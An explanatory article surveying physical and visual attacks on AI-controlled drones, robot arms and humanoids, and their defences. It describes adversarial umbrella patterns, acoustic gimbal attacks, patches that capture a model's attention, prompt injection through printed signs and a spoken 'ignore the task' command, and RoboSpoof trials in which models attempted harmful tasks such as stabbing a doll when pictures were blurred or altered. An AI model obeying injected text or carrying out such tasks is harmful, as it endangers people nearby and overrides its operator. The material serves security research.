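Here f is the focal length in pixels, s is the person's height and d is the distance. With f = 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 m tall and 5 m away is 340 pixels tall in the picture.

If a pattern makes the tracker report a height of 170 pixels, half the person's real height in the picture, the person seems to be 10 m away. The drone flies forward until the tracker's box is 340 pixels tall again. By then the person's real height in the picture is 680 pixels, and the drone is 2.5 m away. This can happen without any fault in the camera, lens or lighting.

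### FlyTrap and the patterned umbrella

Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) used this principle in *FlyTrap*, an attack they presented at the security conference NDSS in February 2026. The person being followed opens an umbrella with a computed pattern and holds it between themselves and the drone. The tracker then draws its box around a small part of the pattern. The attacker could be someone trying to catch a police drone or someone being followed by a stalker, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge both uses.

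A simple pattern makes the tracker's box smaller by a constant factor, so the drone moves closer to compensate and then stops. The team also computed patterns that make the target look smaller to the tracker as the drone gets closer and sees more detail, so the box keeps shrinking and the drone keeps approaching.

For an umbrella, Xie and colleagues calculate the final distance as:

d = λ r d0

Here d0 is the starting distance, λ is the size of the umbrella relative to the person, and r is the share of the umbrella inside the box. The paper defines r by area, but the formula is only correct for lengths. A box with half the area has about 71% of the height. For an umbrella as large as the person, halving the area would therefore bring the drone from 5 m to about 3.5 m, not to the 2.5 m that the formula gives when r is an area. This error affects the predicted distances but not the measured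 ones.

The team first tested the patterns on recorded video with four neural-network trackers. An attack counted as successful if the tracker drew a small box inside the umbrella with high confidence, and the team averaged the results over many thresholds. The patterns designed for a gradual approach scored 53.6%, compared with 33.9% for the simple patterns and 36.0% for an umbrella with a photograph of the person. With a new person in a new place, the gradual-approach patterns scored 34.0%, compared with 12.6% for the photograph. An attacker could therefore prepare the umbrella without knowing exactly where the drone will appear.

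### The white-box trials

For the closed-loop tests, the team built its own drone and attacked trackers whose inner workings it knew. An operator carried the drone towards the umbrella instead of flying it, both for safety and to make distances easier to measure, and stopped when the box returned to its original size. The images determined how far the operator walked, so there was a feedback loop, but the tests left out wind, tilting, braking and errors in the flight controller. They also used the same person and place as the videos used to compute the patterns.

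The trials started from seven distances between 6 and 12 m. Xie and colleagues counted a final distance of 9 m as close enough to catch the drone with a net, 6 m as close enough to attack its stereo cameras, and 0.5 m as a crash. Every pattern brought the drone within 9 m in every trial, but several trials must have started within that distance, so the crash results are more informative. Both gradual patterns brought the drone within 0.5 m every time, and none of the simple patterns did.

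### Three commercial drones

The team then flew three commercial drones without knowledge of their software, ten times each. Here the drones' own controllers did the flying.

| Drone | Starting distance | Within 9 m (capture) | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m (crash) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Already closer at the start | Already closer at the start | 60% |
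| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Already closer at the start | Already closer at the start | 80% |

The capture rate is the share of flights in which the drone came within range of a net, whether or not anyone caught it. The team caught a Mini 4 Pro with a net in a separate demonstration. In one recorded flight, this drone flew forward at 5 m/s while descending at 2.5 m/s, so a person would have had little time to react.

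Xie and colleagues suspect that the two lighter drones lack checks that the Mini 4 Pro performs on its tracker. This is possible, but the starting distances also matter. To crash, the Neo and the HoverAir had to close to a quarter of their normal distance, and the Mini 4 Pro to one twenty-fourth. The results therefore do not show that the Mini 4 Pro is better protected. The success rates are also imprecise because each drone made only ten flights. Six successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 30% to more than 80%.

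A plain black umbrella had no effect on any of the drones in ten repeated tests. Another patterned umbrella with similar colours also failed, so the drones must have approached because of the successful pattern itself, not just because an umbrella hid the person.

### Transfer between trackers

Only one of the umbrellas worked on the commercial drones. It had one of the simple patterns, without the gradual approach. The team had computed this pattern for MixFormer, one of the four trackers, and it looks somewhat like a standing person.

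The tests on recorded video support this. When the team used a pattern on a tracker other than the one it was made for, the simple patterns scored 13.1% on average and the gradual ones 4.0%. The MixFormer pattern scored highest, at 18.2%. Most trackers probably respond similarly to a human shape, while the gradual patterns exploit details of one particular network. The most dangerous version of the attack is therefore also the hardest to use on a drone whose software is secret. An attacker could get around this by buying the same drone and extracting its software, but the team did not try it.

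### Would bystanders notice?

In a survey by Xie and colleagues, 200 people in the United States watched a video of a crowd in which one person held an umbrella on a day without rain. Of the participants, 116 did not notice the umbrella and 19 paid special attention to it. When asked directly, 158 said that using an umbrella in dry weather was not abnormal.

The participants then compared the patterned umbrella with eight ordinary ones from shops. It tied for third most eye-catching, but only ten people chose it as the most suspicious, and three thought that somebody might use it for something illegal. The survey is good evidence that the pattern does not look alarming. It is weaker evidence of how people would react to somebody pointing an umbrella at an approaching drone, and it did not cover the drone's pilot, who can see the box shrink on the screen.

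### Defences against FlyTrap

The team tested three existing defences that look for inconsistencies over time or between different kinds of software. PercepGuard checks whether the tracker's box changes shape and moves as a person's would. VOGUES compares the box with the results of an object detector and software that recognizes body posture. The team also computed patterns adapted to each defence. The table shows how often each defence raised an alarm, averaged over the four trackers.

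| Situation | PercepGuard | VOGUES |
|---|---|---|
| Normal following | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| Ordinary umbrella | Not reported | 66.3% |
| FlyTrap | 60.7% | 88.8% |
| FlyTrap adapted to the defence | 2.8% | 52.4% |

Adapting the pattern almost completely defeated PercepGuard. VOGUES still raised an alarm about half the time, but it did so even more often for an ordinary umbrella, so a drone that stopped at every alarm would often stop unnecessarily in the rain. The team had to retrain part of VOGUES and modify it to follow a single person, which may have made it less accurate. Adapting the pattern reduced the attack's success by at most about 10 percentage points, and increased it for one tracker.

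The third defence, VisionGuard, checks whether the drone's own movement is plausible. In simulation it missed the attack at every setting, even those where normal following triggered an alarm. This is expected, because a drone flying towards a shrinking box moves as smoothly as one following a person walking away.

Xie and colleagues know of no adversarial training designed for this kind of tracker, and they consider one existing image-cleaning method too slow for a drone in flight. They did not test measuring distance separately, which would address the weakness more directly. A drone with stereo cameras could keep a set minimum distance from its target whatever the size of the box, although strong light or repeated patterns can falsify that measurement too.

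### Banshee and the stabilized camera

An attacker can also make a drone follow the wrong person without changing anything in the scene. Many drones carry their camera on a gimbal, a motorized mount that steadies it by compensating for movements that a gyroscope measures. Sound at certain frequencies makes the gyroscope vibrate, so the gimbal compensates for a rotation that never happened.

In *Banshee*, Li, Brewington and colleagues (2026) used this to turn the camera a little at a time in a chosen direction. Trackers rely on a target moving smoothly from frame to frame, so a sudden shift of the picture can make them start following someone else nearby. In simulation, the attack succeeded in 93.6% of trials, with the tracker switching to the wrong target in 75.0% and losing its target in 18.6%. The overall success rate was 95.5% in bench and flight tests with a commercial drone.

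This attack requires more preparation than an attack with an umbrella. In the main threat model, the attacker has an identical gimbal to practise on, attaches a small device to the drone beforehand, and tracks the drone and both people during the attack. The team also assumed that nobody else was nearby. Lens hoods, filters and better exposure control offer no protection, because every image the camera takes is genuine.

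## Robots whose actions come from vision-language models

A drone that follows people uses separate programs to find its target and to steer. In many newer robot arms and humanoids, a vision-language model directly produces the movements. These models take images and text as input and normally output text.

Developers use two kinds of model to control robots. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is trained on recordings of robots at work and outputs movements. A general-purpose model such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, which was not built specifically for robots, takes camera images as input and sends commands to the robot's software. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work in which OpenAI's Astra handled objects better than the best VLAs, so the security of both kinds matters.

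### From pixels and words to a movement

*Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps inside a vision-language-action model (VLA). Visual encoders divide each camera image into small squares and turn each square into a list of numbers, called a token. A text encoder turns the words of the instruction into tokens too. A language model, usually a small one with fewer than seven billion parameters, combines both sets of tokens and produces action tokens, which an action decoder converts into movements. Some models, such as OpenVLA, produce a movement piece by piece, much as a chatbot produces a sentence. Others, such as pi0, start from random numbers and adjust them in several steps until they form a plausible movement.

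For the two-armed robot that Yang, Liu and colleagues attacked in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026), an action consists of seven numbers:

a = (Δx, Δy, Δz, Δrx, Δry, Δrz, g)

The first three numbers give the distance the hand should move in each direction, the next three give its rotation, and g opens or closes the gripper. The output doesn't include the position of the cup the robot is reaching for. If the controller receives a command to move 2 cm to the left, it can't determine whether the cup is there or the model misidentified a bright spot as the cup.

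Only a few squares of the picture matter for most movements, typically those showing the gripper and the object. The model finds them through a mechanism called attention. It gives each square a score s for its relevance to the next movement and converts the scores into weights:

wi = exp(si) / (exp(s1) + exp(s2) + … + exp(sn))

The weights always add up to 100%. If a picture has 256 squares with equal scores, each gets a weight of about 0.4%. If the score of one square then rises by 6, that square gets 61% and the other 255 share the remaining 39%. A small pattern that gets a high score can therefore take attention away from the cup without covering it.

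### How one bad image affects later steps

*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* describes the robot's behaviour with two equations:

a(t) = f(x(t), l)

s(t+1) = T(s(t), a(t))

A vision-language-action model (VLA) f turns the image x and the instruction l into an action a. The action changes the state s (the positions of the arm and the objects), which determines the next image. If a bad image makes the arm knock over a cup, the next image may be sharp, but it will show the cup lying on its side. VLAs learn mostly by imitating successful demonstrations, which contain few examples of recovering from such a mistake.

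Many VLAs also plan several movements from one image. If a model plans ten movements at a time and the robot carries out 20 per second, half a second of motion depends on one image.

Attacks reduce success most on long tasks because there are more opportunities for error. If a robot completes each stage of a five-stage task 90% of the time, it completes the whole task 59% of the time. If an attack reduces the rate per stage to 70%, the rate for the whole task falls to 17%. In simulations by Lu and colleagues, medium-strength laser blinding reduced OpenVLA's success rate by about a fifth in one group of short tasks (from 84.7% to 68.2%), but by more than two thirds in the longest tasks (from 53.7% to 16.4%).

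### Six camera attacks on a robot arm

*Phantom Menace*, presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2026, was the first systematic study of physical attacks on the sensors of VLAs. The attacker has no knowledge of the model and no access to the robot's software. Lu and colleagues chose six camera attacks from earlier security research:

- Laser blinding saturates the sensor.
- Light projection adds a false picture to the scene.
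- Laser stripes exploit the rolling shutter.
- Electromagnetic stripes come from interference with the link between camera and computer, which gives parts of the picture the wrong colours.
- Truncation comes from interference with the same link, but here part of the frame disappears and the remaining parts join up wrongly.
- Ultrasound blur comes from sound that disturbs the motion sensor in a stabilized camera.

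The study also included two attacks on the robot's microphone.

The team first imitated the attacks in software at three strengths and tested four models (OpenVLA, its improved version OpenVLA-OFT, pi0 and pi0-fast) in a simulator called LIBERO. LIBERO's four groups of tasks test spatial arrangement, object recognition, different goals and long sequences. The team then attacked a real Franka Panda arm, which had one camera facing the table and another on its wrist. Each model had learned from one hour of recordings to pick up and place blocks, and it made ten attempts under each attack.

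Without an attack, the four models succeeded in 5, 8, 10 and 10 of their ten attempts. Laser blinding and truncation each reduced all four to 0 of 10. Some arms dropped an object, collided with something, grasped the wrong object or moved erratically. All of these count equally as failures in the success rate, although an arm that swings into a person is much more dangerous than one that picks up the wrong block.

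### Did simulation predict the real results?

Lu and colleagues report strong agreement between simulation and reality. As a test of this claim, the table compares the real arm's results with those from the two groups of simulated tasks closest to moving blocks, spatial arrangement and object recognition. Each cell gives the average simulated success rate at the strongest setting, then the number of successes in ten real attempts.

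| Attack | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | pi0 | pi0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87%; 5 | 98%; 8 | 98%; 10 | 97%; 10 |
| Laser blinding | 0%; 0 | 47%; 0 | 68%; 0 | 74%; 0 |
| Light projection | 63%; 0 | 98%; 1 | 98%; 1 | 96%; 0 |
| Laser stripes | 7%; 0 | 95%; 0 | 95%; 3 | 94%; 0 |
| Electromagnetic stripes | 52%; 0 | 98%; 0 | 98%; 6 | 97%; 0 |
| Truncation | 0%; 0 | 76%; 0 | 95%; 0 | 94%; 0 |
| Ultrasound blur | 0%; 0 | 50%; 0 | 83%; 1 | 89%; 0 |

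Both show that the attacks can work and that OpenVLA is very vulnerable, but their results for the other models mostly differ. Under strong light projection, pi0 succeeded in about 98% of the simulated tasks but only 1 of 10 real ones. Even with so few attempts, the real result is compatible with a true success rate of at most about 45%. The difference is even greater for pi0-fast, which succeeded in at least 89% of the simulated tasks under five of the six attacks but failed all 60 real attempts.

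The simulation method may explain part of the gap. To simulate strong laser blinding, the software mixed 90% of a recorded laser pattern with 10% of the original picture. Two points that differed by 100 grey levels in the original still differed by 10 in the mixture, so a neural network could use the remaining contrast. A saturated sensor would record no difference between them. Real light can also change the camera's exposure, which a fixed overlay does not reproduce.

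The models tested in the real world may also have been more fragile, since one hour of recordings is little training for a new robot and room. The strengths of the simulated and physical attacks are hard to match because a mixing ratio in software doesn't correspond directly to the brightness of a laser or projector.

Lu and colleagues suggest that pi0 and pi0-fast withstood the simulated attacks because they use several cameras, and perhaps because they had memorized which actions belong to which scene. One of the microphone tests, on a different model called OpenVLA-OFT, supports the memorization explanation. Without any instruction, that model still completed 97.6% of the object tasks, because each of those scenes has only one instruction. Success in such a simulator is therefore weak evidence that a robot can cope with a damaged image.

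### Adversarial training against the six attacks

As a defence, Lu and colleagues retrained the models on data of which 30% contained attacked images. They picked the attacks at random from the same six types, at strengths from weak to strong, and then tested the models against medium-strength attacks. The table shows the effect on OpenVLA, which had the most room to improve.

| Attack, medium strength | Spatial tasks | Object tasks | Goal tasks | Long tasks |
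|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser blinding | 68% → 79% | 61% → 84% | 64% → 77% | 16% → 42% |
| Light projection | 59% → 66% | 70% → 74% | 26% → 28% | 14% → 12% |
| Laser stripes | 45% → 82% | 34% → 85% | 17% → 69% | 2% → 36% |
| Truncation | 5% → 36% | 1% → 3% | 12% → 23% | 0% → 0% |
| Ultrasound blur | 0% → 57% | 0% → 67% | 0% → 46% | 0% → 8% |

Training helped a great deal against blur and laser stripes but barely against projection, and in the long tasks the success rate under projection fell slightly. A projected picture can land on objects and look like part of the scene, which may make it harder for the models to learn to ignore. After training, OpenVLA's success rate without an attack was about 3 percentage points lower on average, and the other models lost less or nothing.

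Lu and colleagues describe the trained models as robust to disturbances outside their normal experience, but they tested the models on the same six types of attack used in training. The results therefore don't show how the models would handle other types. The team also tested the defence only in simulation, which matters most for pi0 and pi0-fast because they had little room to improve there but failed on the real arm.

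### Patches that capture a robot's attention

In *VLAGuard*, Yin and Zhang (2026) computed printable adversarial patches that attract the attention a VLA uses to choose its next movement. The attack assumes white-box access to the model. In simulation, the patches raised OpenVLA's failure rate from 23.2% to 100%, and pi0's from 14.5% to 62.6%.

OpenVLA failed in 70% to 80% of simulated tasks when the patch filled only 2% of the view, and in all of them when it filled about 5%. Once the model's attention moved to the patch, it tended to stay there for the rest of the task. Yin and Zhang found that a version of the patch that only attracted attention did far more damage than one that only disturbed the model's general understanding of the picture.

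In one of the control tests, a patch with a random pattern, not designed to mislead the model, raised OpenVLA's failure rate to 49.5%. About a third of the additional failures under attack may therefore come from the presence of an unfamiliar object, and a colourful package on the table might also cause some of them.

Mirrors cause a similar problem. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five robot controllers on the same tasks with and without mirrors. Many performed worse with a mirror present, often because they confused a reflection with the real object, not because the arm hit the glass. A patch detector or flare filter would not catch this confusion, because the camera records the reflection correctly.

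### Attackers who know less

An attacker may not be able to watch a whole task before designing a patch. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* studies an attacker who sees only the beginning of the task and then leaves one fixed patch in place. The simulated tasks had maximum lengths of 220 to 520 steps, depending on the task group. When the patches were based on the first 40 images, 72% to 90% of the attacked runs failed, compared with 33% to 83% when they were based on only ten. Three earlier methods reached 46% to 62% with 40 images. The patches also reduced success rates on real robots. The attacker still needs to query the model and use some information from inside it.

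The attack by Yang and colleagues needed only the model's outputs. They covered a small ball with a computed texture and placed it at random positions on a simulated table. The same ball lowered the average success rates of two VLAs, pi0 and RDT, by 31 to 40 percentage points over 13 tasks. On a real two-armed robot, it had about four fifths of the effect it had in simulation. A ball is visible from all sides, which suits attacks on robots with several cameras, but it also lowered success considerably when only one camera could see it.

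The attack is black-box but difficult to carry out. The team compared the robot's behaviour under slightly different textures thousands of times, which took about a week on a powerful processor. An attacker would need a copy of the model to practise on. Several VLAs, including OpenVLA and pi0, are publicly available, so a company that builds a product on one of them can't rely on secrecy for protection.

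### Training the model to keep looking at the object

Yin and Zhang also developed a defence that uses two copies of the same model. One copy stays unchanged and receives clean images, while the other receives the same images with a patch added. Training adjusts the second copy's visual encoder until its attention falls on the same places as the first copy's and shifts in the same way from image to image. This training happens before the robot goes into service, so it doesn't slow the robot's reactions.

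In simulation, the defence reduced OpenVLA's failure rate under the patch from 100% to 25.9%, close to the 23.2% without an attack. The team recalculated the patches with full knowledge of the defended model, which makes this a stronger test than most. With an older defence, which aligns the model's overall description of the image instead of its attention, 96.6% of tasks still failed. When the researchers removed the part of their own method that protects attention, the failure rate rose to 87.5%, which is good evidence that attention was the weak point.

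They then ran 2,000 trials with a real tabletop arm, which had to move an object, open a drawer, sort and stack cubes, and pour liquid. Each average in the table below comes from 500 trials.

| Condition | Average success | Stacking cubes |
|---|---|---|
| No patch, original model | 71.6% | 66% |
| Patch, original model | 23.0% | 14% |
| Patch, older defence | 40.6% | 29% |
| Patch, VLAGuard's defence | 67.4% | 61% |

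This is one of the few defences for robot cameras that has been tested in a large physical experiment. However, the physical trials did not include the defended model without a patch. It performed as well as the original on clean images in simulation, but that is weaker evidence than a trial on a real arm. In simulation, the defence was tested only on OpenVLA, although pi0 was also vulnerable.

Yin and Zhang say that the method cannot help when the sensor is saturated or the arm hides the object completely, because the relevant part of the image then contains no information. They recommend additional views, depth or touch sensors for such cases. The defence therefore complements protection against strong light but cannot replace it.

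### RoboSpoof and the refusal of dangerous tasks

General-purpose models can refuse a dangerous instruction, a safeguard that conventional robot arms lack, but they have to recognize the danger first. In November 2026 Robocurve, an American company that evaluates robot safety, published RoboSpoof, which tests how a false or unclear picture affects these refusals. ASCII's *人形をリンゴに見せると、AIロボットは刃物で刺そうとする？* (2026) reproduces the company's announcement, *You Can't See Everything*.

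The test covered GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model controlled two real robot arms and received pictures from three cameras after every action. Researchers asked it to do five things: stab an object that was a baby doll, put a connected power socket into water, pour water into a toaster, mix bleach with ammonia, and serve a person a drink from a bottle labelled as bleach. The right response was always to refuse. Researchers ran each task 12 times for every model and kind of picture, for a total of 900 trials.

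| Pictures the model received | Dangerous attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 81 of 300 | 27% |
| Blurred | 263 of 300 | 88% |
| Altered to look harmless | 291 of 300 | 97% |

*Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the RoboSpoof researchers altered the camera images in software and left the real objects in place. In the images the model received, the doll became an apple, the toaster became a pot, and the chemicals had the labels of ordinary drinks. RoboSpoof is therefore a digital attack on a physical robot. To make exactly the same changes, an attacker would have to break into the software or the camera connection, although somebody could put a false label on a real bottle without any technical skill.

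The 97% figure measures how well the deception worked, not how willing the models were to do harm, because a model that sees an apple and is told to stab it has no reason to refuse. The 88% is more worrying. Nothing in a blurred picture indicates that the task is safe, yet the models usually went ahead when they could have stopped or asked for a better view. In the doll task, most models refused when they could see the doll clearly, but models attempted the task in 85% of trials with blurred pictures.

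Gemini 4 Argon was more careful than the other four models. It made an attempt in 45% of the blurred trials, compared with 97% to 100% for each of the others. With altered pictures, it made an attempt in 51 of 60 trials (85%). Its nine refusals account for all the refusals in that condition, so the other four models must have made an attempt every time. A current model can evidently be cautious when images are blurred, although Gemini still made attempts in far too many blurred trials for a robot in a home.

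Arab 48's *ثغرات في ذكاء الروبوتات* (2026) describes the blur as imitating an unclear lens, but the researchers blurred the pictures from all three cameras. A fingerprint on a lens would usually affect only one camera, and the models might have done better with two clear views. Fog, poor focus or a low-quality video link could affect all three. The ultrasound attack in *Phantom Menace* blurs a real stabilized camera, but neither team tested whether a physical attack of this kind also stops a model from refusing.

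The trials used empty bottles and a socket with no power, so they measured whether the robot attempted the task, not whether it caused injury. A separate AI model judged the attempts, and the researchers did not also check where the objects ended up, as Antipov notes.

The 27% for clear pictures also depends strongly on the setup. In September 2026, Robocurve had published a similar test, RoboHarm, with unaltered images. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*, Fable 5.1 and Astra attempted the task in 158 of 160 trials outside the doll task. Fable refused the doll task all 20 times, while Astra never refused it. Three of RoboHarm's five tasks differed from RoboSpoof's, and the instructions may have differed too. The rise from 27% to 88% within RoboSpoof is still a fair comparison, because the tasks and models stayed the same. But if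 a robot rarely refuses harmful tasks with clear pictures, blurring the pictures can't reduce its refusals much further.

Such errors can occur without an attacker. Bhamidipaty and colleagues gave five Claude models six everyday situations, first as written descriptions and then in simulations where the models controlled a robot. The models almost always behaved safely in the written versions, but when controlling the robot they often misunderstood their surroundings. The small model Haiku 5.5 brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so this rate is a poor estimate of how often robots would fail in ordinary use. The results suggest, however, that text-only safety tests can miss failures caused by misreading camera images.

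Robocurve's researchers recommend that robots stop when they lack information, even if the user insists on continuing. This would address the blurred condition but not the altered one, in which the picture is clear and nothing indicates that it is wrong.

### Written commands in front of the camera

An attacker can also exploit a model's ability to read. The visual encoders in many of these models learned from images with captions, so the written word "apple" and a picture of an apple produce similar numbers inside the model. A false label can therefore cause the model to misidentify an object. An attacker can also write a command where the camera will see it, which security researchers call prompt injection. The language model receives the operator's request and the words in the picture together and may follow either.

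*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) presents a systematic way to find signs whose written commands change what a robot does. The software searches through possible wordings, builds a dictionary of promising ones, and uses a second AI model to turn them into images of signs. The attacker has to know the robot's task and be able to test signs on its model, but doesn't need access to the model's inner workings. In one example, the sign is meant to make a self-driving vehicle proceed when it would normally stop for people crossing the road. The sign's appearance matters as well as its wording, because a command that the camera can't read clearly has no effect.

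Burbano and colleagues report that their signs consistently outperformed the best earlier attacks. They also tested the signs on a small robotic car inside a university building. The signs worked in good and bad lighting, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026), and the team plans further tests in conditions such as heavy rain. Large letters probably hold up well for the same reason as the bold stripes used against stereo cameras. Bystanders can easily notice a sign, although they are used to seeing signs.

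A study from the Singapore University of Technology and Design, published in August 2026, used plain sheets of paper. Arab 48 reports that four researchers placed printed text in view of a camera on a robot arm and ran 5,670 trials with three vision-language models, one from OpenAI, one from Google and an open-weight model from Alibaba. The sheets were of four kinds:

| Kind of text | How it could mislead the robot |
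|---|---|
| Ordinary sign | The model may treat a notice as relevant to its task |
| New definition of the task | The model may replace the operator's goal with another |
| Message in the name of an authority | The model may give the text more weight than the operator's request |
| Direct contradiction | The model has to choose between two opposite commands |

The models differed in how easily the sheets misled them. Some sheets that invoked an authority or directly contradicted the operator had high success rates. This fits how prompt injection works, since such text competes with the operator's instruction instead of just adding a detail to the scene.

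A model that follows language more closely may also be easier to hijack. One of the microphone attacks by Lu and colleagues added a spoken command to ignore the task and stay still. On the real arm, OpenVLA-OFT, which has a dedicated component for following instructions, then completed none of its ten tasks, while both versions of pi0 completed nine. The command was spoken, and the two types of model differ in other ways, so this is only indirect evidence about written signs. But it suggests that developers may have to make models somewhat less obedient to users to make them more resistant to commands from strangers.

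The defences against patches do not fit this attack well. VLAGuard trains a model to focus on the objects that matter for its task, which may include a sign. Burbano and colleagues conclude that robots need protection beyond the usual methods for adversarial images. Removing all writing from the picture before the model processes it would stop the printed sheets, but it would also hide road signs, warnings and the word "bleach" on a bottle, which a robot needs to read in order to refuse to pour the contents. A more promising approach would be to let the model use writing as information about the scene but accept commands only from the operator. That is difficult to enforce as long as the same network processes both the writing and the commands.

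## Humanoids that use cameras to place their feet

Humanoids that walk on stairs or rough ground often use depth images to choose where to step, so a false distance could make them fall. A humanoid can't stop in the middle of a step when its images become unreliable, as a robot arm usually can, because one foot is in the air and its body is already moving towards where that foot should land.

### Walking without vision

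A humanoid can measure a lot about its own movement without a camera, using sensors that light does not affect. Joint sensors measure angles and speeds, and a motion sensor in the body measures how fast the body is rotating and which way is down. Software can use recent readings to estimate whether the robot is leaning or slipping, and whether a foot has touched the ground earlier or later than expected.

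These sensors provide no information about ground the robot hasn't touched yet. Researchers call walking with these sensors alone "blind walking". Ren, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *VB-Com* that blind walking limits a robot's speed and that the robot often has to bump into an obstacle before it can adapt to it.

### From a depth image to a foothold

Some robots build a terrain map, a grid of ground heights around the robot. The software uses the sensor's position and tilt to convert each distance measurement into a point in space, and stores the point's height in the grid. The walking controller then places the feet on surfaces that are flat and large enough.

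To place its feet using a map, a robot must know its own position accurately as well as measure distances accurately. If the software gets the sensor's tilt wrong by 1°, the ground 1 m ahead appears about 1.7 cm too high or too low. *Now You See That* (Sun, Su and colleagues, 2026) points out that small errors in the robot's estimated position add up, shift the map and cause misplaced steps. A map also takes time to build, so it may not include a person who has just stepped into the robot's path.

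Other robots use a neural network that converts depth images and body readings directly into joint movements. Developers often train it in simulation, where a "teacher" controller first learns to walk with perfect knowledge of the ground, and a "student" then learns to produce the same movements from imperfect depth images. This design avoids the drifting map, but an error in the image can affect the legs immediately.

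With either method, the robot may have to place its feet very precisely. In *RPL*, a 2026 study described below, a Unitree G1 with feet 21 cm long walked across stones 25 cm wide, which left 2 cm at each end of the foot. With the example stereo camera from earlier (a focal length of 400 pixels and 10 cm between the lenses), an error of one pixel changes a measured distance of 1 m by about 2.5 cm.

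### How quickly a lean becomes a fall

A simple model of a standing robot is an inverted pendulum, a weight balanced on top of a stick. If its centre of mass is at height h and has moved a small horizontal distance x from the point of support, gravity accelerates it further away:

acceleration = (g / h) × x

Here g is 9.81 m/s². The acceleration grows with the lean, so the lean grows exponentially. Once the fall is under way, the time it takes to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) is:

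T = √(h / g)

For a centre of mass 0.9 m above the ground, T is 0.30 s. In half a second the lean grows about fivefold, so 2 cm becomes 10 cm. A lean that starts from rest grows only 2.7-fold in that time, because it first has to gather speed. Shorter robots tip faster, and T is 0.27 s for a centre of mass at 0.7 m.

The model shows how much time a robot has to react, not when it will hit the ground, because a real robot can push with its ankles, swing its arms or take another step. Even so, depth images often arrive too slowly for balance. At ten images per second, a lean can grow by almost 40% between images. Robots therefore balance mainly with their joint and motion sensors, which they can read much more often. They use cameras to decide where to place the next foot, and a badly placed foot can start a lean that the robot then has to correct using those sensors.

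In *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, a survey of four-legged robots, Sabouri (2026) argues that foot placement on stairs depends on depth measurements accurate to the centimetre. According to Sabouri, false terrain data can make a robot slip and then fall, typically in less than a second, or roughly one cycle of steps. The pendulum calculation makes this timing plausible, but Sabouri did not measure it. The passage concerns attacks on LiDAR and cites no experiment in which an error of a few centimetres made a robot fall. Sabouri classes only 15 of the survey's roughly 130 sources as direct tests on quadrupeds.

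Humanoids probably tolerate less error than quadrupeds because they have only two feet to support them. Sabouri describes how an emergency stop on a staircase may itself cause a quadruped to fall, and humanoids share this problem. A humanoid that loses its vision may therefore need to keep walking, at least until it reaches a stable position.

### Falls from ordinary depth errors

Sun and colleagues measured how much ordinary camera errors affect walking. They trained software to make clean simulated depth images resemble those from a real depth camera, and tested simulated humanoids on stairs, gaps and platforms. A controller trained with only simple random noise succeeded in 43.0% of runs, compared with 98.9% for one trained on realistic errors.

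The most important part of this training imitated the holes that appear in a depth image where the left and right pictures don't match. Without it, the success rate fell to 90.4%. Ordinary stereo errors can cause many failures if a controller hasn't learned to cope with them, although this test did not show how large a single error must be to cause one.

On a real humanoid with a stereo depth camera, the fully trained controller succeeded in 88 of 90 trials. Both failures happened on the way down outdoor stairs, where it succeeded in 13 of 15 trials. Sun and colleagues explain that gravity amplifies small mistakes during descent and that the edge of the current step partly hides the next one, where stereo errors are largest. This is reasonable, but two failures are too few to establish that descending is harder, especially as the robot completed all 15 trials on a longer staircase.

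### VB-Com and switching after a stumble

VB-Com combines a controller that uses a terrain map with one that walks without vision. Two other neural networks predict how well each controller would do over the next few moments, using a score that rewards progress and steady movement. These predictions use only recent readings from the robot's joint and motion sensors. VB-Com therefore detects errors in the terrain map only from their effect on the robot's movement.

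During steady walking, the vision controller has the higher predicted score and keeps running. If the robot hits an unexpected obstacle or steps into a hole, both scores drop sharply. VB-Com switches to blind walking when the vision score falls below the blind score, or when the blind score falls well below its own recent average. Without the second condition, simulated robots reached only 48% of their goals, compared with 86% at the best setting. VB-Com also delays a switch while the joints are moving fast, because a sudden change of controller could be dangerous.

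Ren and colleagues corrupted the simulated terrain map by adding random errors to the heights, shifting the map forwards or sideways, and raising or lowering it. The robots had to cross gaps and hurdles and avoid obstacles on the way to eight goals.

| Strength of map errors | Goals reached with vision only | Goals reached with VB-Com | Share of time steps with a collision, VB-Com |
|---|---|---|---|
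| 0% | 73.6% | 84.1% | 1.5% |
| 30% | 72.8% | 82.2% | 2.1% |
| 70% | 55.4% | 82.5% | 2.1% |
| 100% | 48.7% | 84.8% | 2.6% |

The blind controller alone reached 83.8% of the goals, about as many as VB-Com at every level of error. VB-Com's advantage is fewer collisions while the robot's map is accurate. It does not reliably prevent falls, since about 30% of its runs ended early even with a perfect map. The courses were deliberately difficult, and the map extended only 5 cm farther than the widest gaps.

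The team then used VB-Com on two real humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the larger H1. With an empty terrain map, a robot recovered after colliding with two hurdles. In another demonstration, it stepped into an unseen gap and took a longer step to recover. Ren and colleagues don't report how many trials they ran, so these demonstrations don't provide a success rate. The robots built their maps with head-mounted LiDAR, not cameras. The results support blind walking as a fallback, but they don't show that the robots can resist false camera images.

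VB-Com doesn't use images to detect faulty vision, so an attacker could not evade detection by making a false image look realistic. But VB-Com reacts only after the robot stumbles. It also returns to vision once the robot is walking steadily again, even if the map is still wrong, so a false surface that remained in view could make the robot stumble repeatedly.

### CAP and continuous blending

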